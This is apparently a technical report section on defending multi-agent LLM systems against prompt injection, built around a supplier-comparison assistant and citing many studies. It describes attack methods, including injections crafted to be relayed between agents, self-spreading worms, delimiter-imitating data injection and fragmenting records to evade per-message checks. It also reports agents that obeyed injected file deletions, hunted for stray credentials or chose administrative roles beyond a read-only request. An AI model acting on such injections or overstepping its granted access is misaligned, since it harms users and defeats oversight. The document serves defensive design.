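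The protection largely disappeared when the team adapted its attack to the system's structure. The team first asked the system ordinary-looking questions that led the agents to reveal their roles and connections, then wrote text that each agent on the route would treat as part of its job and pass on. The attack compromised the agent that read the hostile content in 76% of attempts on average, and the whole system carried out the instruction in 58%. This makes r about three quarters, though the models tested were from 2024 and 2025 and exchanged free text.

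An attack can weaken as agents pass it along. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises tests of AgentWorm, a self-spreading attack, on the agent framework OpenClaw. When agents passed the instruction on only in their own words, its meaning degraded, and the attack travelled three steps on average. When they passed on a web address or an installable skill, the attack averaged more than four steps in tests that stopped at five. A link can remain intact in a summary and lead the next agent to the original text.

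Adding honest agents could also dilute the influence of a corrupt one. Liang and colleagues give each agent a contamination score from 0 to 1. In each round, an agent averages the scores of the agents that send it messages and raises that average to a power of 1 or more. Its own score then rises by that fraction of its remaining distance to 1. With a power of 1.4, a clean orchestrator's score after one round is (1/5)^1.4, or about 0.11, if one of its five sub-agents is fully contaminated, and about 0.015 if one of twenty is.

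In tests, the model predicted fairly well which agents an attack would affect most, but it overestimated the absolute effect. Those tests varied the connections between agents, so they don't show whether more agents dilute an attack. The averaging is also an assumption, and it fails in the download example, where the orchestrator acted on the false error because it came from the only supplier whose price was missing. Successful reports from fifty other suppliers wouldn't have provided that price.

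### Testing the independence assumption

The exposure formula treats each hostile item as an independent attempt with the same chance of success. A similar assumption did not hold when Gray Swan tested Opus 4.5 with repeated attempts. The table shows those results, reported by The Decoder, alongside two coding tests from Anthropic's system card for the model.

| Test | Success with one attempt | Attempts allowed | Success if independent | Measured success |
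|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Coding, standard thinking | 0.7% | 200 | 75% | 17.5% |
| Coding, extended thinking | 0.3% | 200 | 45% | 10.0% |

The Gray Swan results fit a simple model in which each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of cases and no chance in the other 37%. The model gives average success rates of 4.7% with one attempt, 34% with ten and 63% with 100, all within half a percentage point of the measurements. Three measurements are too few to establish that cases divide this sharply, but they do rule out independent attempts with the same success rate in every case. The first coding result fits the same pattern if 17.5% of scenarios are vulnerable and each attempt in those scenarios has a 4% chance of success.

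These percentages don't apply to 100 readers. In the tests, every attempt was hostile and aimed at the same goal, and in the coding tests the attacker could also revise the text after each failure. Additional readers normally open different items, most of which are harmless. If q is 1% and p is 4.7%, the exposure formula gives a 4.6% chance of compromise over 100 items, whether one agent or 100 read them.

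Retries are an exception, because they expose the system to the same hostile item again. For example, an orchestrator that restarts a failed reader and sends it back to the same page gives the attacker a second attempt. *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) reports a very small test of one prompt on a root agent with sub-agents. The system revealed protected information in none of five trials when the prompt was sent once, but in three of five when it was repeated up to 15 times. Automatic retries also made AgentWorm more successful with several models.

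Hostile items also tend to occur together, since a dishonest supplier may control several of the pages that an agent opens. Suppose an attacker is active in one task out of ten and controls 10% of the items in those tasks, so that q is still 1% across all tasks. With 1,000 items per task and p at 0.2%, the chance of at least one compromise averages 1.8%, slightly less than the 2% from the simple formula, but it is 18% in the tasks the attacker targets. A designer who knows only the average could badly underestimate the risk to an assistant that compares suppliers.

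### Checking one agent's work with another

Redundancy is a common reason to add agents, but its effect depends on what the second agent may do. Suppose two agents read the same hostile item and each obeys it with probability p. If either agent can cause the harm alone, the second one nearly doubles the risk, unless the two always fail together. If the harm requires both to agree, the risk is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

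where ρ is the correlation between their failures. With p at 0.2% and independent failures, the chance that both obey is one in 250,000. With a correlation of 1, it is one in 500, the same as for a single agent.

Mao and colleagues describe a run in which two agents, both running Minimax-M2.5, obeyed the same injection. The user wanted advice on Python from a page that also contained an instruction to delete a file. The worker fetched the page, deleted the file and returned the advice. The verifier then fetched the page too, confirmed that the advice covered the requested topics, and carried out the same deletion. The experimenters had secretly given one of the system's four sub-agents the attacker's goal, so at least one of these two obeyed the injection without having been given that goal.

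The verifier confirmed that the answer matched the page but did not check whether either agent had changed anything else. Its permission to delete files also made it a second target. Another run might have finished safely without a verifier. The worker changed a file's permissions as the user had asked, but the verifier then followed an instruction planted in memory, let anyone modify a configuration file, and reported that everything was in order.

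A single run can't show how often such failures coincide. The forgery experiment gives a rough estimate, because the team recorded which questions the weaker model got wrong when it read alone and when it worked as a sub-agent. In Codex, it failed both times on 20 questions, compared with about 14 expected by chance. In Claude Code, it failed both times on 5 questions with the archivist's note, compared with 2.4 expected, and on 57 with the five documents, compared with 56.7 expected. These results correspond to correlations between about 0.01 and 0.16. With p at 0.2%, a correlation of 0.16 makes a joint failure about 80 times as likely as it would be if the agents were independent, but still only about a sixth as likely as a single failure.

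That estimate covers different questions with the same kind of forgery. Results varied far more between kinds of forgery. Codex with a weaker sub-agent failed 44 times with the archivist's note and never with several documents that repeated the falsehood. An attacker who finds a kind that works can use it on every copy of the model. In a small trial, *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* likewise found that a prompt that worked well on one agent was likely to work well on others.

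Two different models may share fewer weaknesses than two copies of the same model. Mao and colleagues found that when all four sub-agents had reported and some evidence contradicted the risky response, the orchestrator still preferred that response in 24.0% of tasks if the correction came from its own model family, and in 3.3% if it came from another. This is only indirect evidence about whether the same text would mislead two different models, because it measures how orchestrators treat corrections.

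Among tasks with at least one unsafe response, the orchestrator adopted unsafe advice in 63.8% when it could choose how many sub-agents to consult, and in 33.5% when it had to consult all four. But the risk spread through the system in 28.6% of tasks when the orchestrator could choose, and requiring it to consult all four lowered that rate by only five percentage points. With two of the eight orchestrators, the rate rose slightly. Consulting all four produced more support for the risky response as well as more evidence against it. A safer response was available in 84.0% of the tasks where one sub-agent recommended a dangerous action, but it decided the outcome in only 25.0%.

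### Message paths and arrangement

Each new agent also adds routes along which an instruction can travel. *Topology Matters* (2025), which studies how private information leaks between agents, lists the directed connections for several arrangements. In a star, every agent communicates only with a central orchestrator, so N agents, including the orchestrator, have 2(N − 1) connections, one in each direction between the orchestrator and each other agent. If every agent can write to every other, there are N(N − 1) connections.

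The supplier assistant's six agents have 10 paths in a star and would have 30 if every agent could message every other. With an orchestrator and twenty sub-agents, a star has 40 paths and a fully connected system has 420. Adding one more sub-agent creates two more paths in the star and 42 in the fully connected system. Inspecting every message is therefore manageable for a developer using a star, and the work grows in proportion to the number of sub-agents.

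The number of direct connections between agents is a poor guide to how well an attack spreads. In the adapted attack by Liang and colleagues, the success rate averaged about 64% in a star, 61% in a tree, 57% in a ring and 54% in a chain. It was lowest, at 51%, in a mesh, where agents have more direct connections. A chain has as many connections as a star, but a message between its two ends must pass through every agent in between. The hub of a star receives every report and issues every brief, so an attacker who influences it needs few other agents. In a mesh, agents also receive messages from others that the attacker hasn't reached.

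Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupting Ties*, found a similar advantage for dense connections in a different experiment. They replaced some agents' answers with biased ones and counted how many later decisions changed, in tasks such as predicting whether a patient would return to hospital. Decisions changed most often in chains and cycles, and less often in meshes and fully connected systems. In a star, corrupting the central agent had a larger effect than corrupting one at the edge. The agents all worked on the same case and could outvote a wrong answer. Sub-agents that read different websites usually can't, because only one of them has seen the hostile page.

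Other studies disagree about which arrangement is worst. *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (2025) cites earlier work in which fully connected teams were vulnerable to hostile agents. *BlindGuard* (2025) calls the star high-risk because an attacked agent can broadcast widely, but the defence it tested had more trouble containing prompt injections in a chain. In *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), the most vulnerable arrangement depended on the model, and the differences shrank once the attacker optimised the attack for the system's routing. On this evidence, a designer can't pick an arrangement that is safe against every attack. The star's practical advantage is that the developer can check all messages in one place.

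### The argument for many confined readers

The opposite argument is that some readers will fail, but the system can be designed so that an attacker gains almost nothing from each failure. Each reader gets a few items, has no consequential tools, and can return only a restricted answer. Adding such readers leaves nqp unchanged if the total reading stays the same, while r falls towards zero. A system with 100 of them could then be safer than one agent that reads the same pages and has access to the company's email and database tools.

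A low cap can make such a system less safe. If the supplier assistant could have only two sub-agents, its developer might give web reading, mailbox searches and database queries to one and leave email and code execution to the other. A hostile page would reach an agent that already holds contract prices and can request web addresses the attacker chooses. With five sub-agents, the web reader would have no such data to leak. A cap on sub-agents doesn't limit reading either, since two agents can open 1,000 pages.

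*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) gives the best evidence that confinement works across several agents. It tested CaMeL, a design that stops untrusted data from choosing an agent's actions, on 949 attacked tasks for each model and configuration. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of tasks on average. When CaMeL protected each agent separately, the rate fell to 0.2%, and every remaining success depended on data that lost its protection when it passed from one agent to another. Extending the protection to data passed between agents stopped all the attacks.

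Free-text delegation gave much weaker protection against the adapted attack by Liang and colleagues, which still reached its goal about three-quarters of the time once it had compromised a reader. But the attacks on CaMeL came from a benchmark and were not adaptive. Attacks on one model, GPT-5.5, never succeeded even without protection, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* warns against treating this as evidence of general robustness. The attacks that still succeeded also give some support to the argument for a low cap on sub-agents, since each boundary between agents is another place where a developer can forget to extend the protection.

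### No experiment isolates the number of agents

No published experiment appears to have varied only the number of sub-agents. Such a test would compare one reader with 5, 20 and 100, while keeping the total amount read, the models, the tools and the form of reports the same. It would also need to count actual harm, because the exposure formula predicts that the chance of a first compromise should stay about the same.

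None of the closest studies isolates the effect of adding sub-agents. Naik and colleagues added two agents to their OMNI-LEAK system, but the new agents had different jobs and read no additional hostile text. Mao and colleagues varied how many sub-agents the orchestrator had to consult, but the pool always had four members, one of them corrupt, so consulting more of them also made the orchestrator more likely to consult the corrupt one. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* tested 14 kinds of attack on a system that always had six agents.

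*WebWeaver* (2026) did vary the number of agents, from 5 to 20, and its attack worked consistently well at every size. However, the attack aimed to discover how the agents were connected, which might help an attacker plan an injection but isn't one. The paper describes 2 to 10 agents as typical of research and practical systems. Moonshot's claimed 300 is far more than these experiments tested, so nobody has measured whether a system that large fails in the same way.

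## Isolating the sub-agents that read external data

Designers can limit the harm done by sub-agents that read external data, even if they expect some of them to obey an attacker. Most multi-agent products already give each sub-agent its own context, but an injection can still spread through the sub-agent's report. Stronger designs also restrict the report, so the system usually completes fewer tasks.

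### Four kinds of isolation

Giving a sub-agent its own context keeps the pages it reads out of the orchestrator's context. This helps because an injection stays in the context of the agent that read it, and the model reads it again at every later step. *AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on an undefended agent. In tasks with four tool calls, injections succeeded 60.53% of the time when the agent first read them in the first round, 15.38% in the second and 5.88% in the third.

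A separate execution environment gives a sub-agent its own process, files and credentials. *MechMath Agent Team* (2026) describes a mathematical research system in which each sub-agent can write only to its own sandboxed directory, and its results reach other sub-agents only after validation and the orchestrator's approval. A separate context doesn't guarantee this isolation. In *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026), sub-agents start with their own prompts, but general-purpose ones have full access to the file system and can run shell commands, so a compromised one could leave an instruction in a file that another sub-agent will read.

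Setting network access separately for each sub-agent controls which addresses and services it can contact. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that a sandbox that permits email still lets an injected agent send out sensitive data in a plausible message. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) says that a model that might see both hostile text and private data shouldn't produce outbound links or images, since either can carry the data out.

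A restricted return channel limits the form of the sub-agent's report, for example to a number or one of a few fixed words. This limits a compromised sub-agent's influence on the orchestrator, while the other three kinds of isolation limit what it can reach directly.

### Why a separate context is not enough

A sub-agent that reports in free text can repeat or paraphrase any of the attacker's text it has read. The SQL agent in OMNI-LEAK had its own context, but its report still contained a request to email the Social Security numbers.

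*Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (Cheng and Tsao, 2026) seems to show the opposite. Cheng and Tsao ran 22,899 attacks on an email assistant, taken from an earlier competition, against a single agent using GPT-5 mini, and 649 succeeded. They then divided the assistant into a reader that couldn't send email and an actor that could but saw only the reader's summary. With free-text summaries, two of the 649 attacks succeeded. When they kept the single agent and had it write a summary in JSON, a standard format of named fields, 92 succeeded. With two agents and JSON summaries, none did.

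The split therefore helped much more than the format, but the competitors had written these attacks for an agent that read the email itself. Cheng and Tsao did not test attacks designed to survive a summary. Testing only attacks that had already succeeded once also exaggerates the benefit of both changes, because some would probably have failed on a second try against the same single agent. Even in the full design, 63.7% of the reader's summaries contained injected content. Liang and colleagues wrote their adapted attack for agents to pass on, and it usually survived free-text reports.

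### The dual-LLM pattern

Willison's proposal keeps the attacker's text away from the model that chooses actions. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted content and has no tools. A controller between them, which is an ordinary program, stores the content under variable names. If the employee asks the supplier assistant to summarise the latest email, the steps are as follows.

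1. The privileged model, which has seen only the employee's request, asks for the latest email and names the result $VAR1.
2. The controller fetches the email and stores it under that name.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1.
4. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the summary as $VAR2.
5. The privileged model asks the controller to display $VAR2, and the controller shows the employee the text.

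The privileged model sees only the names $VAR1 and $VAR2. Willison allows one exception, when the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed set of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is one of them and pass it to the privileged model.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses this pattern formally and concludes that an injection can't add a tool call but can still change the data in a call that the privileged model has already planned. In one of the paper's examples, the quarantined model copies private notes into a reply, which the system then sends as planned.

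Willison himself called the solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and it fails if a single mistake lets untrusted text reach the privileged model. The employee still reads the summary, which an attacker could use to persuade him to copy private data into a website.

### CaMeL

Two years later, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out a more serious flaw in the pattern. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, so an instruction in the notes can make it return the attacker's address. The assistant then follows its original plan and sends the document to the attacker.

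Their system, CaMeL, adds a record of where each value came from. According to Willison's *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), the privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program, calls the tools and asks the quarantined model to extract values of a stated type, such as an email address. The interpreter tags each value with its source and who may read it, and tracks which values depend on which others. In CaMeL, these tags are called capabilities, though they aren't references of the kind Hardy preferred.

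Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against policies written as Python functions, according to *CaMeLoT* (2026). For the supplier assistant, one policy might allow email to known contacts but require the employee's approval for an address that came from a web page.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* calls the first guarantee control-flow integrity. The user's request and other trusted information determine the program, and untrusted data can only affect which of the program's existing branches runs. For example, if the program orders a part when the supplier's page lists it as in stock, the page can still trigger the order. CaMeL's strict mode also tags values that depend on which branch runs, so a policy can take the page's influence into account.

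The second guarantee, that data goes only where it should, depends on policies that users have to write and maintain. Frequent requests for approval can also lead people to approve them out of habit. *Operationalizing CaMeL* says that some features of Python make it hard to prove where information flows, and recommends a simpler language designed for security.

Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that the quarantined model could be smaller and cheaper, because extracting values is easier than planning. This is reasonable if the only concern is that the model might obey an injected instruction, since it has no tools. But in the forgery experiment, weaker models accepted false records that stronger ones usually questioned. A small quarantined model may therefore make false values more likely, even if it can't start an unauthorised action.

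CaMeL's protection can also fail when one agent briefs another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* shows this with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, each protected by CaMeL. The user wants a summary of job applicants sent to a colleague on Slack, and the database contains an injection. The orchestrator's planner never reads the injection, but its program inserts the summary, which carries the injection, into the notification agent's brief. The notification agent treats the brief as its user's request, so its planner reads the injection and adds a step that emails the attacker.

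Multi-CaMeL addresses this by sending the brief and the untrusted values through separate channels. The receiving planner reads the brief but refers to the values, which keep their tags, only by name. In the supplier assistant, a sentence from a web page must therefore not become part of the messenger's instructions, even if the orchestrator has never read that sentence.

### Planning first, or one reader per document

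*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) includes both designs in a set of six. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger a consequential action. The strictest, the action selector, lets a model choose from predefined actions but never shows it the results.

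In the plan-then-execute pattern, the agent commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any external data. For example, an assistant asked to send today's schedule to the user's manager plans to read the calendar and then send one email to the manager's address. An injection in a calendar entry can't add a second email or change the recipient, but it can change the planned email's text. CaMeL extends this pattern by replacing the list with a program.

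In the map-reduce pattern, a separate model instance reads each document and returns a restricted result, and a final step combines the results. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of finding this month's invoices and emailing them to the accounting department. Each reader answers only whether its file is an invoice. A malicious file can cause its reader to include it wrongly, but it can't affect how the other readers classify their files. The final step can be ordinary code. If it uses a model with tools, the system has to check that the readers' answers can't contain instructions.

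Map-reduce suits the supplier comparison because each site supplies its own price, so no sub-agent needs to read two sites. Using a separate sub-agent for each site is also more secure than using one for all six, because a hostile page then can't alter the other five suppliers' prices.

### AgentSys

These designs work less well when the agent has to decide its next step from what it has just read. AgentSys lets the main agent plan one step at a time. With each tool call, the main agent specifies the fields to return and their types, such as a name and an email address, both as text. The tool's raw output goes to a new worker, which also receives the list of fields and a short record of earlier tool calls, but not the user's request. The worker extracts the values and returns them as JSON.

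A worker can also call tools and start other workers. Before it uses a tool that changes something, another model checks the call against the user's request. This validator doesn't receive raw tool output, but it does receive the call's arguments, which the worker wrote after reading that output. If the validator rejects the call, a further model removes text that looks like instructions, and the worker tries again, up to a set limit.

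In AgentSys, the main agent reads the values the workers return, unlike the privileged model in the dual-LLM pattern. Wen and colleagues describe these values as schema-validated, but the check they specify requires only that the answer be a parseable JSON object. A field for a supplier's name can therefore contain a sentence addressed to the main agent, and the validator doesn't check the main agent's own tool calls. AgentSys makes attacks less likely but doesn't guarantee that untrusted text can't determine an action.

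Wen and colleagues also tested attacks designed to get through the returned fields. The overall attack success rate rose from 0.78% with a standard attack to 1.43% with a handwritten one and 2.06% with an automated attacker that revised its text after each failure. In banking tasks, the automated attacker succeeded 6.94% of the time. These tests used GPT-4o mini.

### What isolation costs in completed tasks

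Wen and colleagues compared several defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, Slack, travel and office work. The results below are for GPT-4o mini. IsolateGPT separates planning from execution. The last row shows AgentSys with workers but without the validator or the step that removes suspicious text.

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacked cases in which the attacker succeeded |
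|---|---|---|
| None | 63.54% | 30.66% |
| IsolateGPT | 6.25% | 0% |
| CaMeL | 29.97% | 0% |
| AgentSys | 64.36% | 0.78% |
| AgentSys, separate workers only | 56.10% | 2.19% |

Isolation also used more tokens. The undefended agent used 0.82 million in the test, AgentSys 3.25 million and CaMeL 6.09 million.

Reports of CaMeL's effect on completed tasks differ widely. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance on AgentDojo as comparable to that of an undefended agent, which the table contradicts. GPT-4o mini may be too weak to write a complete program before seeing any data. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* found that multi-CaMeL lost fewer tasks as models improved, with modest losses for the strongest ones, but it tested CaMeL without any policies. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* that GPT-5.2,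 a stronger model, completed 86.5% of tasks without a defence and 36.5% under CaMeL with strict tracking and policies. Better models may therefore lose fewer tasks from planning in advance but still lose tasks because of strict rules about data.

Isolation may limit agents even more than these results show. Wang and colleagues argue that existing benchmarks favour isolation because the user's prompt usually specifies the whole task. Real agents often have to follow a configuration file or choose their next step from what they find. For example, the employee might ask the assistant to follow the ordering procedure on a supplier's website. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this a fundamental limitation, because the planner can't determine the steps without reading the untrusted page. None of the eight defences that Wang and colleagues tested combined high trustworthiness, high utility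 and low latency.

### What an attacker can say through each return channel

The number of different reports a channel allows roughly measures how much an attacker can express through it. A channel with k possible reports carries at most log₂ k bits. The table applies this limit to possible reports from the supplier assistant's web reader.

| Return channel | Example | Upper limit | What an attacker can still do |
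|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Is the component in stock? | 1 bit | Give the wrong answer |
| One of a fixed list | One of six delivery periods | 2.6 bits | Choose the wrong item |
| Validated record without text | Price with a million possible values, one of three currencies, delivery in 1 to 365 days | 30 bits | Falsify any value within its range |
| Record with a text field | The same, plus 200 characters of notes | About 1,300 bits | Write a short instruction or a false explanation |
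| Free text | A report of 1,000 tokens | About 16,600 bits | Write almost anything, including links and false errors |

The free-text figure assumes a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, and the figure for notes assumes 95 possible characters. Both are upper limits, since most combinations are nonsense. Thirty bits could encode about four characters, but the orchestrator would have no reason to read a price as letters.

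The harm also depends on what the system does with the answer. If a "yes" automatically releases a payment, an attacker who controls that one bit can steal money. A false price may do little damage if a person reads the comparison before placing an order.

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) bars its quarantined agent from returning free-form text. The agent can return values such as integers and booleans, alone or in a record whose fields all have approved types. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* recommends using fixed lists of values, fixed schemas and required field names between agents, and says that these eliminate the free-form channels attackers use. A fixed list does eliminate them, but a schema that permits a text field leaves one open. The guide also warns that structured outputs and isolation greatly reduce the risk but don't remove it.

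Error messages need the same restriction. In the download example, the harmful text reached the orchestrator as an explanation of why the price was missing, so a numeric price field alone wouldn't have stopped it. AgentSys workers report failures with one of a fixed set of error types, so they can't include a link or a suggested fix.

### False values in permitted fields

Even a perfectly restricted channel can carry a false value. A dishonest supplier can publish a false price without an injection, and an accurate reader will report it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues make a similar point about their invoice example, where an attacker who can alter a file could replace it with a real invoice. Isolation limits the attacker to the kind of false information he could have supplied without an injection. But if a page also contains text from other people, such as customer reviews, one of them may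 be able to change the price that the reader reports.

Choi and colleagues studied this problem in July 2026 under the name "agent data injection". The model mistakes the attacker's text for trusted data, such as the sender of an email, the identifier of a button or the record of an earlier tool call, rather than for an instruction. To cause this, the attacker imitates the punctuation that separates fields. A conventional parser still treats the text as part of the message, but a language model may interpret it as a new field or a second message. As in the download example, the agent continues with the user's task but relies on false information.

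In tests on six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, these attacks succeeded 31.3–43.3% of the time on JSON data and 33.3–100% on web page elements. The team also demonstrated attacks on real products, including browser agents that clicked the wrong button and coding agents that ran a stranger's command. Choi told The Hacker News that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had confirmed the attack was valid but had not told his team of any released or planned fix.

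The team then tested defences on AgentDojo with GPT-5.2. Without any defence, ordinary injections succeeded in 0.2% of 935 attempts, while data injections succeeded in 49.1% of 108. A filter on incoming text did not lower the data injection rate, which was 50.0%. CaMeL without policies, which is essentially the dual-LLM pattern, reduced it to 25.0%. The remaining attacks succeeded because they caused the quarantined model to extract the wrong values.

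CaMeL's normal mode should have done much better but allowed 23.1% of attacks. The team traced this to a bug that dropped the tags when the quarantined model extracted a value. Strict mode stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 36.5% of its tasks in that mode.

Adding random characters, which an attacker can't predict, to field names reduced the rate to 28.7%, while the agent still completed 83.3% of ordinary tasks. Many of the remaining attacks added a false entry to a list that the agent processed as a whole. For the supplier assistant, the equivalent would be an extra quotation that the system includes in its comparison.

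### Scanning free-text reports

Some sub-agents, such as those that summarise documents or review code, have to return free text. Claude Code scans sub-agent reports, which offers some protection in these cases. According to Anthropic, the scan disables an imitation control tag or turn marker by inserting a backslash. It also adds a warning line at the top of a report that imitates a control tag or mentions permission settings, but it doesn't add one for an imitation turn marker. The scan doesn't change the report's wording, so a code review that discusses permission settings arrives intact, but so does an instruction written as an ordinary sentence.

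The backslashes may also protect less than they would in conventional software. In the main JSON test by Choi and colleagues, the attacker's fake quotation marks already had backslashes in front of them, so a parser would have treated them as ordinary characters. The attacks still succeeded 34.3% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5. The team didn't test Claude Code's control tags, and the warning line may help, so the result doesn't show that the scan fails, but it suggests that developers shouldn't assume a model will treat an escaped tag as harmless text.

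### The web reader as a quarantined reader

The supplier assistant's original web reader could open pages and return any text. A quarantined version would only find prices and delivery times in text that other software has fetched.

Before any page is fetched, the orchestrator chooses the fields it needs based on the employee's request. An ordinary program then fetches the page from each of the six suppliers' known sites, removes text that a person viewing the page would not see, and passes each page to a new reader sub-agent. Each reader runs in its own process and has no tools, network connection, company files or credentials. The reader returns a record, and code rejects any record with an extra field or a value outside the permitted range.

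| Field | Permitted values | Filled in by |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | One of the six on the list | The fetching program |
| Page status | Loaded, refused or timed out | The fetching program |
| Result | One price found, no price or several prices | The reader |
| Unit price | 0.01 to 10,000.00 | The reader |
| Currency | Euro, dollar or pound | The reader |
| Delivery time | 1 to 365 days | The reader |

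The fetching program fills in the supplier's name based on the site it opened, so a page that claims to quote another supplier's price can't get it recorded under that supplier's name. The program also reports whether the page loaded, which prevents the page from faking a loading error.

If the dishonest supplier claims that visitors must download a program to see his prices, the orchestrator learns from the record only that the page loaded and contained no price. It can leave the price blank or ask the messenger to request a quotation from the supplier's known contact. This protection works only if the developer separately removes the code runner's permission to open the supplier's site.

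The employee may also want to read warranty terms, which don't fit into a number or a short list. The controller can store the reader's summary as a variable and show it to the employee without links or images, labelled with the name of the supplier's site. The orchestrator receives only the variable's name. If the orchestrator includes the summary in an email, the messenger should receive the summary as data, separately from its instructions.

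The supplier can still lie about his price or delivery time. Code can flag a price that is unusually low compared with past orders, and the employee can confirm it before buying. Six readers have the same total exposure as one, but a compromised reader can now falsify only one supplier's record and summary.

The mailbox reader needs a slightly different design because it handles private messages as well as strangers' text. An ordinary program can read the sender's address from the mail server, check that the sender is one of the six suppliers, and give each message to a separate reader. If a message contains a fake email from a rival supplier, the program still records any price in it under the real sender. This protects the comparison even if the model doesn't notice the forgery, but not if an attacker has taken over a supplier's real email account.

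The fixed record will sometimes leave out information the employee needs. A supplier might offer a discount on large orders or announce that it will soon stop making the component. For the discount, the reader can report several prices, and the employee can open the page. The record has no field for the announcement, so the comparison could recommend a component that won't be available next year. The developer could add a yes-or-no field for discontinued products once someone notices the problem. A general notes field would capture more unexpected information, but if the orchestrator could read it, the supplier could again use it to send the orchestrator instructions.

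## Limiting permissions and checking messages between agents

A quarantined reader is safe because it can't do anything of consequence, but the supplier assistant also needs sub-agents that can. The database agent has to see contract prices, the code runner to run programs and the messenger to send email. A developer can limit what these sub-agents can do and check the messages between them. The limits hold even when an attacker deceives a model, while most of the checks only make the deception harder.

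### Least privilege for each role

A tool list determines which functions a sub-agent can call, but the credential behind a tool determines what each call can do. A credential is the password, key or token that identifies a program to another service. If the database agent's query tool logs in as an administrator, an injected query could change records as well as read them. Under least privilege, the credential would allow the tool only to read the tables for orders and contracts.

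The developer can also limit a credential to one task and a short period. When the employee asks for the comparison, the system could issue a token that covers only that component's records and expires after ten minutes. A stolen token would soon stop working, and an agent following an instruction planted in its memory couldn't use the token in next week's session. An attacker could still make full use of the token during those ten minutes.

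Agents sometimes find credentials that nobody meant them to have. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit a login error and searched configuration files and environment variables for other tokens. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an employee who asked for read-only access to billing data. Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control, and a classifier blocked the request. Anthropic doesn't attribute either incident to an attacker. Keeping tokens out of the sub-agent's reach is safer. The sub-agent sends its request to a gateway, an ordinary program that checks the request against the sub-agent's role and adds the token itself.

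A rule in a prompt is much weaker than a sandbox restriction, because it sits in the same context as the attacker's text. In one example from OpenAI's Codex documentation, a sub-agent debugs a site in a browser. Its sandbox lets it write to the project's files, and only its prompt tells it not to edit the application's code. An injection on a page could override that prompt but not a read-only sandbox.

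### Allowed steps with a prohibited result

Least privilege doesn't stop an attacker from misusing the permissions that agents need for their normal work. The database agent is allowed to read contract prices, the orchestrator to brief the messenger, and the messenger to email the six suppliers. An attacker could use these permissions to send one supplier a rival's prices, and every check could still pass.

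*Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes how individually permissible calls can gradually add up to more than the user authorised for the session. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) reports a multi-agent case with no outside attacker, in which a monitor of delegated tasks missed harm done through an authorised action.

In *Deny Without Disabling*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) compared checking messages between agents one by one with checking them together. They split protected records into fragments, so that each message passed a check for the complete record, and a later agent proposed an action using the whole record. Checking messages one by one let through 413 of 480 prohibited actions (86%), while checking them together let none through. Both methods completed 459 of 480 authorised actions. The test shows how the problem works,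 but the 86% failure rate doesn't measure how common it is, because the team built the fragments to pass. When models wrote their own messages from assigned fragments, an agent reassembled the prohibited record in only 3 of 60 cases.

The researchers also varied the total number of agents and the number holding fragments separately. Adding agents without fragments didn't affect the combined check. When the researchers spread the record over as many agents as possible, the check failed to connect the fragments in 19 of 168 runs, although every fragment was present. The check's decline in performance from a smaller split to a larger one was statistically significant for only one of seven teams of models, so this is weak evidence that the number of agents holding fragments matters and weaker evidence about the total number of agents.

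Some violations remain invisible even to a monitor that sees a whole run. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, give the example of a scheduling assistant that may reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. If the reason influences which free slots it offers, it leaks something about the reason, though each offer looks normal. The rule it breaks compares two runs, t and t′:

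if low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)), then α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′))

In this rule, low is the declared purpose and other ordinary input, hi is the confidential context, and D picks out the part of that context the agent may use. The agent's disclosure is obs, and α keeps the features of obs that matter to the policy. If two runs differ only in information the agent may not use, their disclosures must match. A single run always satisfies the rule because it matches itself. A monitor therefore has to compare runs to detect violations without risking false alarms.

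The supplier assistant could break such a rule by emailing one firm to ask for a quote below €4.10, a figure taken from a rival's contract. The database agent and the messenger would both be within their permissions, and a filter that looks for contract records would miss the leak because the email contains only a plausible target price. A tester could change the rival's price in a copy of the database, repeat the request and see whether the email changes.

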